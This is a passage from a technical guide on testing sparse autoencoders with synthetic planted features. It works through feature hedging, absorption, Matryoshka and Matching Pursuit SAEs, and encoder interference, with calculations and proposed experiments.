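The L1 penalty helps prevent mixing only if mixing makes the latent fire more often. In the positively correlated case, a latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires weakly when feature 2 appears alone, and these extra firings increase the penalty. The mixing was clear at a penalty weight of 0.001 and gone at 0.1. In the hierarchical case, feature 2 never appears alone, so there are no extra firings to penalise. In the anticorrelated case, the encoder's negative weight on feature 2 can only make the latent fire less.

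Even a strong penalty may not remove the mixing completely. As in the section on sparsity, the best amount of feature 2 to include in a latent that fires only with feature 1 is the difference between feature 2's two firing rates, which is 0.1 here. Anyone repeating the test can check for leftover mixing of that size.

The decoder bias was wrong even in the independent case: the data had no offset, but the bias learned 0.2 times feature 2, exactly that feature's firing rate. As in the section on dictionary size, the bias lowers the squared error by supplying the missing feature's average contribution, in this case from 0.20 to 0.16. Chanin and colleagues compare the bias to a latent that is always on. An experimenter should therefore compare both the decoder directions and the bias with the planted features.

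### Why squared error rewards a mixture

To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss of a single latent as its direction turned from feature 1 to feature 2. The latent has length 1 and is tied, meaning its encoder weights equal its decoder direction. In their first example, 30 per cent of vectors contain feature 1 alone, 10 per cent contain both features, and the rest are empty. The loss is lowest when the latent points between feature 1 and the sum of the two features.

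The exact position of the minimum takes only a short calculation, which is not in the paper. A tied latent with direction $w$ and no bias reconstructs $x$ as $(w \cdot x)w$, so its expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - w^\top M w, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = 0.3\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

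The error is lowest when $w$ is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction in which $w^\top M w$ is largest. That direction is (0.96, 0.29), about 17 degrees from feature 1.

| Latent | Error when feature 1 fires alone (30%) | Error when both fire (10%) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Best direction | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent introduces a small error in 30 per cent of vectors, but it more than halves the large error in the other 10 per cent. This lowers the total squared error because squaring gives large errors more weight.

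This agrees with the paper's loss curves and with an equation for the minimum in an earlier post by the same team, *Feature Hedging: Another way correlated features break SAEs*. Solving that equation for these probabilities gives a weight of 0.77 on feature 1 and 0.23 on feature 2, which is the same direction. The paper also reports that an L1 weight of 0.1 does not move the minimum. By the same calculation, that penalty moves the minimum less than 0.2 degrees, away from feature 1.

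Chanin and colleagues also swapped the two probabilities, so that the features fire together in 30 per cent of vectors and feature 1 fires alone in 10 per cent. The best direction is then about 40 degrees from feature 1, almost halfway to feature 2. Its error is 0.046, compared with 0.300 for the correct latent.

If squaring causes the problem, an unsquared error should reduce it. In the first example, the average length of the error is 0.10 for the correct latent and 0.15 for the mixed one, so the correct latent has the lower loss. In the swapped example, it is 0.30 for the correct latent and 0.07 for one halfway between the features. The post proposed a "snap loss" that starts with the squared error and later switches to the unsquared one. It recovered feature 1 in all the two-feature cases but failed when the features were more strongly correlated, and it made no noticeable difference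 on a language model.

### How much mixing to expect

A decoder bias changes the calculation slightly. An SAE with one latent and a bias can only return points on a single line. The line with the lowest squared error runs through the mean of the data along its direction of greatest variance, so the covariance matrix replaces $M$. For two perpendicular features with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and covariance $c_{12}$, the best latent is tilted away from feature 1 by an angle $\theta$, where

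$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c_{12}}{v_1 - v_2}.$$

At strength 1, a feature that fires at rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and the covariance of two features is the rate at which they fire together minus the product of their rates. In the hierarchical case, features 1 and 2 have variances of 0.1875 and 0.0475, and their covariance is 0.0375. The best latent contains 0.25 times as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, which matches the observed ratio. For independent features, the covariance and the tilt are both zero.

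In the positively correlated case, the formula gives a ratio of 0.23. The post likewise found only slightly less mixing there than in the hierarchical case, although the correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.13. The mixing falls only slightly because feature 2 fires in 12.5 per cent of vectors instead of 5, which brings its variance closer to that of feature 1. If the two variances were equal, the best line would lie at 45 degrees for any positive covariance.

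The formula does not apply directly to the anticorrelated case. Latent activations cannot be negative, so using the best line would require the latent to stay active even on empty vectors, which the L1 penalty discourages.

A larger experiment in the post shows that firing rates can confuse the comparison. It has 20 features and an SAE with five latents. Five features fire in about 25 per cent of vectors and are uncorrelated with one another, and the other 15 fire in about 10 per cent. The SAE mainly learned the five frequent features, but its latents also included parts of all the others. When the rate of the less frequent features rose to 15 per cent, the mixing became much worse, which the post attributes to a stronger effective correlation.

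For a weakly correlated pair, however, that change raises the firing correlation by only about 12 per cent, while it raises the covariance by a third and narrows the gap between the variances by more than a third. According to the formula, this roughly doubles the tilt, mostly because the less frequent features now contribute more variance.

### With enough latents

Chanin and colleagues repeated the positively correlated and anticorrelated cases with two latents, keeping the L1 weight at 0.001. The SAE recovered both features perfectly each time, so correlation alone was not enough to cause mixing. The same SAE method failed only when one of the features had no latent. The five-feature and 50-feature tests in the section on sparsity fit this result, because those SAEs had a latent for every feature and recovered the correlated features when L0 was right.

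The control covers only weak correlations and one weak penalty, so it does not show that a full-width SAE always handles correlated features correctly. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that a latent for one feature can fail to fire when another feature is active, even if the two do not always occur together, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. An L1 penalty can also favor composed latents for pairs of features that often occur together, as the four-feature experiment showed.

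Spare latents make composed latents more likely, even when features are uncorrelated. *Broken Latents* (chanind and Till, 2024) trained an SAE with eight latents on four independent, perpendicular features, each firing in 20 per cent of vectors. Two of the extra latents died, one duplicated another latent, and one represented two features together. When both of those features fired, only the composed latent was active, which lowered the L1 penalty. A tied SAE recovered all four features and let the other latents die. A tied latent that represents a pair also responds to either feature alone, so it cannot specialise in the combination as easily.

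### Several latents sharing one feature

*Broken Latents* also tests SAEs with too few latents for 20 perpendicular features. The firing rate rises from the first feature to the last, up to 0.3, while the strength falls from 20 to 1. Features 4 to 8 (counting from 0) matter most to the squared error because they have the largest product of firing rate and squared strength. When all the features fired independently, both tied and untied SAEs with five latents learned exactly these five.

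chanind and Till then made feature 12 fire whenever feature 5 or 7 did. Feature 12 contributes too little to the squared error to earn its own latent, and the tied SAE added part of it to the latents for features 5 and 7. Each of these latents also gained a small negative component of the other's feature. The probable reason is that when features 5 and 7 fire together, both latents add some of feature 12, and the negative components reduce the excess.

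The five latents remained perpendicular to one another, which is possible even when latents mix features. Suppose the latents for features 5 and 7 each contain 0.3 of feature 12. This adds $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ to their dot product. If each also contains −0.045 of the other's feature, those two terms together subtract 0.09. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity, which the section on sparsity used as the sign of mixing, would then be zero, as it is for the planted dictionary.

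The mixing did show up in the latents' activations. Each clean latent had a single peak in its activation histogram, while the two mixed latents had four. Each mixed latent fired strongly on its own feature and weakly when feature 12 appeared without it, which produced two peaks, and the negative component split each of those in two. Penalising weak activations removed the mixing. The peaks were easy to separate because each feature always fired at the same strength, and chanind and Till had little success with the method on language models.

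The result was worse when the shared feature was important. With feature 6 firing whenever feature 5 or 7 did, the SAE used two latents for mixtures of the three features and the spare latent for feature 3. With the extra penalty, every latent matched a single planted feature, but none matched feature 6, even though that feature contributed most to the squared error. An experimenter who checked only whether each latent matched a planted feature would not have noticed that feature 6 was missing.

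Another test used a single latent and four features. Feature 0 fired in 30 per cent of vectors, features 1 and 2 each fired in 40 per cent of those, and feature 3 fired independently of the others. The latent mixed the first three features and excluded feature 3. Extending the covariance calculation to four features gives a best latent whose cosine is 0.80 with feature 0 and 0.42 with each of features 1 and 2, so one latent can align substantially with several features at once.

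### Looking for hedging in language models

Without planted features, researchers can't directly tell which features a latent mixes. Chanin and colleagues instead examine how existing latents change when an SAE is given more latents. If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature. In the example with the 17-degree tilt, the original latent would move from (0.96, 0.29) to (1, 0), and this change is almost entirely along the new latent's direction.

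Their measure, the hedging degree, starts with a trained SAE with $L$ latents. They add 64 latents to one copy and continue training this copy and an unchanged one on the same data. For each original latent $i$, $\delta_i$ is the difference between its decoder directions in the two copies. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\|P_{\text{new}}\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\delta_i\|\right),$$

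where $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the new latents and $P_{\text{rand}}$ onto the space spanned by 64 random directions. A positive value means that the original latents changed along the new directions more than chance would explain.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the hedging degree was much higher for narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the SAEs grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty reduces mixing between positively correlated features.

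The size of $h$ depends on how many latents the experimenter adds. It kept rising until about 250 were added, so values are comparable only when the same number is added. Feature splitting could also contribute to $h$, because an existing latent may shift when a new one takes over some of its cases. The trend with width is what we would expect from hedging, but $h$ does not measure the share of a latent that comes from other features.

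### Isolating the effect of one correlation

The four original cases do not isolate correlation, because the firing rate of feature 2 also changes, from 20 to 5, 12.5 and 17.5 per cent of vectors respectively. A cleaner design keeps every firing rate fixed, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did in their five-feature test of L0, where every feature fired in 40 per cent of vectors and only the sign of the correlations changed. In a test of hedging, the feature that the latent should represent also needs a clearly larger variance than the one left out, or even a tiny correlation could tilt the latent substantially.

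One suitable design plants ten perpendicular features at strength 1. Feature A fires in 25 per cent of vectors, feature B in 10 per cent, and eight independent features in 20 per cent each. A single pair doesn't need a Gaussian copula. The generator draws A first and then draws B at one of two rates, depending on whether A fired:

| Correlation between A and B | B fires, given A | B fires, given no A | Expected cosine of A's latent with B, if B has no latent |
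|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 | About −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

B fires in 10 per cent of vectors in every row. The positive entries in the last column come from the tilt formula, and the negative entry assumes that the latent fires only with A. All the entries in that column assume a very weak sparsity penalty. At these rates the correlation can range only from −0.19 to 0.58, and at the upper limit B never fires without A, which makes the pair a hierarchy.

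The experimenter then trains SAEs with 9, 10 and 20 latents at each correlation, using several seeds. With nine latents, the SAE should leave out B, which has the lowest variance, and A's latent should follow the last column. With ten, the mixing should disappear. If it persists, the likely causes are the sparsity setting or poor optimisation, not a shortage of latents. With 20, the experimenter can see whether spare latents become composed ones, and whether this happens more often as the correlation rises. Repeating the runs with a stronger L1 penalty should reduce the mixing at positive correlations but not at the negative one.

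Random correlation matrices are less suitable for this purpose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlation scale of SynthSAEBench from 0 to 0.25 and saw only small effects. But their generator shrinks the whole factor matrix if the variance any feature gets from shared factors would exceed its total variance. With 16,384 features and a rank of 25, this should start at a scale of about 0.13, so higher settings produce no stronger correlations, and the typical correlation between two of the underlying normal variables stays below about 0.08.

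Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied the correlation between two properties of text instead of between planted vectors. They generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject, and oversampled sentences that combined two chosen values, such as positive sentiment and science. For two language models, they then compared latents with these labels. The average scores of supervised classifiers and one kind of SAE held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then fell, while those of SAEs trained on differences between pairs of activations stayed level at every correlation tested. Oversampling also makes both values more common unless the experimenter compensates, so the test does not fully separate correlation from frequency.

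Average scores can hide hedging almost completely. Suppose an SAE learns 1,000 perpendicular features, but ten of its latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with a correlated feature. Each of those ten still has a cosine of 0.95 with its own feature, so all 1,000 pass a threshold of 0.9, and the MMCS is 0.9995. The experimenter should print the full matrix of signed cosines between latents and planted features, with each latent in the row of its matched feature, and check the entries for the correlated pairs.

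If the planted directions of A and B are not orthogonal, even a perfect latent for A has a nonzero cosine with B's direction. The experimenter can correct for this by fitting the latent's direction as a weighted sum of the two planted directions and reporting the weight on B. Repeating the fit with B replaced by a feature that fires as often as B but is uncorrelated with A shows how large the weight can be by chance.

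## Testing with hierarchical features

As the previous section showed, an SAE with a single latent for a parent feature and its child, such as "dog" and "golden retriever", mixes the two. Giving each feature its own latent fixes this but allows feature absorption, in which the parent's latent doesn't activate whenever the child feature is present, and the child's latent also includes the parent's direction. In feature splitting, the parent has no latent of its own, and several latents each cover some of its cases.

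*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found such gaps in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A second latent, which fires on variants of "short", supplies the missing "starts with S" direction. Someone who looked only at texts where the first latent fires would miss the gap.

### A parent and a child by hand

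Take the data from the previous section, in which the parent fires alone in 30 per cent of vectors, parent and child fire together in 10 per cent, and the rest are empty. The directions are $d_p = (1, 0)$ and $d_c = (0, 1)$, and both features have strength 1. An SAE with two latents and no biases can reconstruct every vector exactly in two ways:

| | Planted dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
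| Parent's latent: encoder, decoder | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (1, −1), (1, 0) |
| Child's latent: encoder, decoder | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (0, 1.41), (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations when the parent fires alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations when both fire | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| L0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean L1 cost | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Recall of the parent's latent | 100% | 75% |
| MMCS | 1 | 0.85 |

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so any L1 penalty favours absorption. The parent's latent misses a quarter of the parent's firings, but its precision is still 100 per cent because it never fires without the parent.

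Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases. They give the parent's latent the encoder row $d_p - \delta d_c$ and the child's latent the decoder column $d_c + \delta d_p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both features fire, the parent's latent has activation $1 - \delta$ and the child's has activation 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. In the example, the L1 penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.40 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1.

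The proof lets the child's decoder column grow longer as $\delta$ rises, which L1 SAEs normally forbid. With a column of length 1, the cost is

$$0.3 + 0.1\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right),$$

which falls only to 0.44 but still falls all the way. The planted dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and new seeds or longer training will not help. An SAE with its decoder frozen at the planted directions would have a higher loss than the absorbing one, which identifies the objective as the cause.

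Scores based on direction can miss absorption altogether. In Gemma, the decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a supervised classifier. In the example, the cosine between the composed direction and the parent is 0.71, but it falls to about 0.12 if the child is eight times as strong as the parent. The composed direction then has a cosine of 0.99 with the child, and the MMCS is above 0.99. Both planted features therefore pass a threshold of 0.9, although the recall of the parent's latent is still 75 per cent.

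### When the parent never fires alone

Suppose instead that whenever the parent fires, exactly one of its two children fires with it. Latents for $d_p + d_{c1}$ and $d_p + d_{c2}$ can then reconstruct the parent and the active child with one active latent instead of two. A separate parent latent would be redundant, so the SAE can drop it, and the parent splits into two latents.

If strengths are constant, the data do not determine the planted directions, so this is not a failure of the SAE. The nonzero vectors take only two values, and adding any vector $v$ to the parent's direction while subtracting it from both children's leaves those values unchanged. If the strengths of parent and children vary independently, the vectors fill parts of two planes that meet along the parent's direction, so the data determine that direction, although an L1 penalty may still favour others.

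There is a continuum between absorption and splitting. If the children's latents absorb the parent completely, the recall of the parent's latent equals the share of the parent's firings in which no child is active. For example, if children are active in 90 per cent of the parent's firings, the parent's latent has 10 per cent recall. The experimenter should measure this share in the generated data, after the generator has applied its hierarchy rules.

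### Absorption in trained SAEs

Chanin and colleagues planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1. Feature 0 fired in 25 per cent of vectors and the other three in 5 per cent each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million vectors. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, while keeping its overall rate at 5 per cent, and the SAE learned the absorbing dictionary for that pair. The latents for features 2 and 3 remained correct.

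The weights matched the hand example. The parent's latent had the right decoder direction but a negative encoder weight on the child feature. The child's latent had the right encoder but a decoder that combined both features. In the sample activations for this test in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, only the child's latent fired when both features were present, at 1.42, close to the expected $\sqrt{2}$. The parent latent's recall would be 80 per cent, since the parent feature fires without the child in 20 of every 25 cases where it is present.

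The L1 weight was only 0.00003. By the calculation above, absorption lowered the total loss by less than 0.000001, but it did so without increasing the reconstruction error. Weakening the penalty therefore does not prevent absorption when the hierarchy is strict.

#### Partial absorption

When the parent's strength varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the parent's latent often fired weakly instead of going silent:

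| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent has a fixed direction, so it always adds the same amount of the parent, about 0.78 here. The parent's latent adds the rest. When the parent's strength is below 0.78, the reconstruction contains too much of the parent, and no latent can subtract the excess.

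Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It barely lowers recall, because with that spread the parent's strength falls below 0.78 in only about one in 70 cases. The correlation between the parent's strength and its latent's activation is a better measure, since it also reflects the drop from 1.00 to 0.22. SynthSAEBench scales a child's strength with its parent's, which keeps their ratio steadier and should make full absorption more likely.

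#### Imperfect hierarchies

In one test, the child feature fired with the parent 95 per cent of the time and alone the other 5 per cent. When both features were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.61 instead of 1 with an L1 weight of 0.005, and did not fire at all with a weight of 0.02. At the higher weight, the child's latent also fired at 0.70 when the child was present alone, which reconstructed about half of the child and wrongly added half of the parent.

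In the $\delta$ construction, a small amount of absorption reduces the L1 term in proportion to $\delta$, while the squared error when the child fires alone grows only as $\delta^2$. Some absorption therefore always lowers the total loss, and the best amount rises with the penalty and with how often the features fire together. In the two-latent control of the previous section, the second feature fired alone more often than with the first, and the penalty was 0.001. The predicted absorption was too small to see, which fits the perfect recovery reported there.

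#### Absorption under a limit on L0

To find out whether absorption occurs without an L1 penalty, Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 perpendicular features, including one parent and its child. The parent fired in 40 per cent of vectors, and the child fired in 60 per cent of those. Each of the other ten features fired in 15 per cent of all vectors. With $k = 2$, the SAE showed clear absorption.

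These rates give a true L0 of 2.14, slightly more than the SAE could use, so the planted dictionary exceeds the limit. The absorbing dictionary fits because it needs only 1.90 active latents on average. The experiment shows that a tight limit causes absorption, but not what happens when the limit is at or above the true L0, where both dictionaries can reconstruct every vector. Repeating it with $k$ at 2.2 and 3 would show this.

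### Missing and split features without a hierarchy

A feature can have no latent of its own, or too many, for reasons unrelated to parent and child features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found both problems while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people. They also reproduced both problems in synthetic data.

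Makelov and colleagues call the first problem occlusion. In one attention head, SAEs learned latents for almost every name in the role of indirect object but for few names in the role of subject. The directions for the subject names were slightly shorter. The synthetic version summed two random vectors, one from each of two groups whose average lengths matched those of the two roles. Across a grid of settings, SAEs easily found a latent with an F1 of at least 0.9 for each feature in the longer group, but had more trouble with the shorter group. The difference shrank and then disappeared as the F1 threshold was lowered, so the weaker features did have latents, but less accurate ones. In a test of hierarchy, parents and children should therefore have equal strengths at first, because a weak parent could otherwise score badly due to occlusion.

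The second problem is over-splitting. The data came from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2. A two-latent SAE found the two centres over a range of penalties. But an SAE with 1,000 latents, built from random samples of the same distribution without training, had a lower loss than the best two-latent solution at every penalty tested. Trained SAEs with many latents also used many of them.

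Noise probably explains this result. The average squared length of a vector is 104, of which the centre contributes 4 and the noise 100. Two latents can reconstruct almost none of the noise, while 1,000 can reconstruct some of it. The data contain no hidden subtypes, so the extra latents do not stand for any. Before treating several latents for one parent as evidence of hierarchy, an experimenter who adds noise to planted trees should run a control with the same noise and no children.

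### Tied weights

Absorption can occur only if the encoder differs from the decoder. If the two are tied, a parent latent with direction (1, 0) fires whenever the parent is present, with or without the child. A composed latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) would also fire, at 0.71, when only the parent is present. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tied SAEs recovered the planted features in the four-feature test.

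They did so again with ten features in nine dimensions, where the features had pairwise cosines of about ±0.1 and a standard SAE still showed absorption. But the reconstruction error was no longer zero, probably because a tied encoder cannot adjust its weights to cancel interference from overlapping features. A commenter on the post argued that such small, symmetric tests give untied weights little chance to be useful. The follow-up, *Broken Latents*, came about because tied SAEs for Gemma-2-2B still seemed to suffer from absorption or something similar. The cause may be the mixing described in the previous section, which occurs in tied SAEs with fewer latents than features.

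### Matryoshka SAEs

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) change the loss to reduce absorption. The first group of latents in a Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the input on its own. If that group contains the parent's latent but not the child's, and the parent's latent doesn't fire on vectors that contain the child, the group has nothing to reconstruct those vectors with.

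The synthetic data contained a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, with some siblings mutually exclusive and a true L0 of 1.23. Both a standard and a Matryoshka SAE had 20 latents, one per planted feature. The Matryoshka SAE was trained with ten group sizes drawn at random at each step, always including the full dictionary. In the standard SAE, a parent's latent stopped firing when a child was active, and the child's decoder direction resembled the parent's. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent's latent stayed active, and each decoder direction matched its own feature with small traces of others. The results are shown as heat maps, without a recovery score or a count of how many seeds gave the same result.

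The training settings also differed in that only the Matryoshka SAE had a controller that steered its L0 towards the true value. Absorption lowers L0, so the controller may have contributed to the result. Running the standard SAE with the same controller would separate the controller's effect from that of the Matryoshka design.

On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs, with explained variance of 70 and 72 per cent respectively. They conclude that absorption comes from short-sighted training objectives and is not a fundamental limit. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues object that the inner groups are in effect very narrow SAEs, so the method reduces absorption but increases hedging.

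#### The trade-off by hand

The parent and child from the start of this section show the size of the trade-off. Assume the inner group contains only the first latent, and its loss has weight $w$ relative to the loss of the full SAE. For vectors with both features, the inner group's squared error is 2 in an absorbing SAE and 1 with the planted dictionary. These are 10 per cent of vectors, so absorption adds $0.1w$ to the squared-error loss. It reduces the L1 penalty, counted over both groups, by $(0.1w + 0.059)\lambda$.

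But the inner group also has the incentive to hedge that the previous section described. If the first latent tilts by an angle $\theta$ from the parent towards the child, the second can correct the reconstruction when both features fire, but not when the parent fires alone. Ignoring the L1 penalty, the total error is

$$0.3(1 + w)\sin^2\theta + 0.1w(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

which is lowest at $\tan 2\theta = \frac{2w}{3(1+w)}$.

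| Weight of the inner loss, $w$ | Tilt of the parent's latent | Penalty above which full absorption beats the planted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9° | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 4° | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 1° | 0.08 |
| 0 (standard SAE) | 0° | 0 |

With equal weights, the tilt is about half the 17 degrees found in a one-latent SAE. The second latent has a parent component of -0.16, because it has to remove some of the parent when both features fire. Both latents still have a cosine of 0.99 with their own features, so only the full matrix of signed cosines would reveal the problem.

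A lower inner weight reduces hedging but weakens the protection against absorption. Chanin and colleagues also improved Matryoshka SAEs by tuning the level weights, but found that some hedging and absorption remained. In this example, a weight of 0.05 would be a good choice if the L1 penalty were well below 0.08. The best weight depends on the firing rates and the depth of the tree.

### Matching Pursuit SAEs

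*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead. The planted data follow a tree in which directions on different levels are perpendicular and directions on the same level overlap slightly. The paper calls this conditional orthogonality and uses it to stress-test SAEs designed on the assumption that all features are nearly perpendicular. After each step of its Matching Pursuit SAE, what remains of the input is perpendicular to the latent just picked, so the next step fits something the last one left out.

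In the two-feature example, two such steps make the planted dictionary stable. If the child latent's direction tilts slightly towards the parent, giving it a parent component of $s$, the first step selects the tilted latent when both features fire. The squared error after two steps is then about $s^2$, compared with zero for the planted dictionary. Small tilts towards absorption therefore raise the loss, unlike in an L1 SAE.

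Full absorption still has zero error, because the composed latent reconstructs the pair in one step. With two steps allowed, the two dictionaries have the same loss, and the outcome depends on the initialization. Absorption has the lower loss when only one step is allowed. Experimenters testing this method on a deep tree should allow at least as many steps as there are active features in a typical vector, then train from several seeds to see which solution the SAE reaches.

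### HiPACE and the predicted boundary

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a formula for when absorption is worthwhile, but they define absorption differently. In their version, the children lose their latents and a single parent latent represents the whole family. Each child's direction is $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent's direction, the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. Several children can fire at once, and the parent fires only when at least one child does.

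Suppose $m$ children are active and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Giving every child its own latent costs $\lambda m$ and leaves no error. Using only the parent's latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 m$, because all the differences between the children are lost. The parent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 m}{m - 1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is 0.50 for two active children, 0.375 for three and 0.33 for four. With one active child there is no boundary, because a single latent can represent that child exactly.

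#### The synthetic sweep

Zhang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$ in 64 dimensions. They drew 20,000 vectors per combination, with each child firing with probability 0.3. For each combination, they found the penalty at which using the parent alone gave a lower loss in half of the vectors with at least two active children. This penalty differed from the formula's value by at most 5.3 per cent across all 30 combinations.

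This agreement is only weak evidence about SAEs, because the check involved no training. It compared the same two costs used to derive the formula, vector by vector, so it tested only whether one typical value of $m$ could stand in for the whole distribution. The paper uses the most common value, but the point at which half the vectors switch depends on the median. In a family of eight, among vectors with at least two active children, the most common number of active children is two and the median is three. The formula gives $2\alpha^2$ for two and $1.5\alpha^2$ for three. This gap is much bigger than any error in the sweep, so the median is the safer choice.

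The evidence from trained SAEs covers a smaller grid of 16 combinations. In 12 of them, TopK SAEs switched from children to parent within one step of the predicted $k$. In the other four, which were the only combinations with 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent together with latents for the differences $r_i$.

The formula compares only two pure strategies, and a hard limit on active latents can favour a mixture. Suppose four children are active, $\alpha^2$ is 0.25 and the SAE may use two latents. Using the parent's latent and one difference latent leaves an error of 0.75, compared with 0.94 for two child latents at their best strengths and 1 for the parent's latent alone. A family of 16 has about five active children on average, so the limit is often lower than the number of active children. The boundary is a useful guide for small families and an L0 penalty, but not for large families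 under TopK.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the predicted pattern in SAEs for Pythia-160M, using families of nouns. Their preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, whereas the theory required −0.6 or lower. They then developed a second measure on one set of families, froze it, and tested it on new families, where it gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. This suggests that the SAEs contain some family structure, but it is weaker evidence for the boundary itself, because the original measure failed and the tests on real activations had to use proxies for the quantities in the formula.

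### Telling absorption from hedging

Absorption and hedging can both produce a latent that contains parts of a parent and a child. *Feature Hedging* contrasts their causes and their effects on the weights. The numbers in this table come from the hand example, with two latents for absorption and one for hedging:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Squared reconstruction error |
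| Features with a latent | Parent and child | Only one of the two |
| Firing pattern required | A hierarchy, strict or nearly so | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Gets worse | Gets better |
| Decoder of the parent's latent | Parent only (cosine 1) | Parent with some child (cosine 0.96) |
| Encoder of the parent's latent | Parent minus child | Same mixture as the decoder |
| Encoder–decoder cosine | 0.71 | 1 |
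| Parent's recall when the child is absent | 100% | 100% |
| Parent's recall when the child is present | 0% | 100% |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.070 |

Hedging produces a close match between encoder and decoder, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as a mismatch and rule it out in Pythia because the median cosine between the two was 0.94. That result is evidence against the kind of absorption in this table, not against hedging.

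A low encoder–decoder cosine does not prove absorption either, because a good encoder may differ from the decoder to cancel interference between overlapping features. A more direct test is to measure the recall of the parent's latent separately when the child is active and when it is inactive. If absorption is partial, recall may stay high in both cases, so the experimenter should compare the latent's mean activation instead.

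A simple design keeps the parent's firing rate at 40 per cent and varies only how often a child fires with it. If one child fires in 10, 20 or 36 per cent of all vectors, full absorption would reduce overall parent recall to 75, 50 or 10 per cent, respectively. Each setting needs a control in which the child fires at the same rate but independently of the parent. Training SAEs with one, two and four latents then shows absorption replacing hedging as the SAE gets wider.

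## Separating dictionary errors from encoder errors

An SAE can learn every planted direction and still misidentify which features are active. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the task of learning the features from the task of approximating each vector as a sparse combination of them. If an SAE has poor firing scores, the experimenter needs to know which task failed, because improving the encoder will not fix a wrong dictionary.

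### Interference between overlapping directions

Suppose two planted directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, have a cosine of 0.8, and an SAE's encoder rows and decoder columns both equal them. When feature 1 fires alone at strength 1, the encoder computes 1 for latent 1 and 0.8 for latent 2. A bias of −0.8 would keep latent 2 at zero, but latent 2 would then also stay at zero whenever feature 2 fired alone at a strength below 0.8.

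Changing the encoder rows to (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) solves this problem. Each row has a zero dot product with the other feature, so the encoder returns both strengths exactly. The new rows are 1.67 times as long as the original rows, so they amplify any noise in the vector by that factor.

An encoder can cancel overlap in this way only if the directions are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. In the triangle example, which has three directions in two dimensions, suppose features 1 and 2 both fire at strength 1. An encoder whose weights are the planted directions returns 0.5 for each, because each feature partly cancels the other.

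No other weights and bias get every case right. Latent 1 must return 1 both for $d_1$ alone and for $d_1 + d_2$, so its weights must have a dot product of zero with $d_2$. By the same reasoning, their dot product with $d_3$ must be zero. The three directions add up to zero, so the dot product with $d_1$ must be zero too, and the bias must be 1. Latent 1 then wrongly fires when only feature 2 is present.

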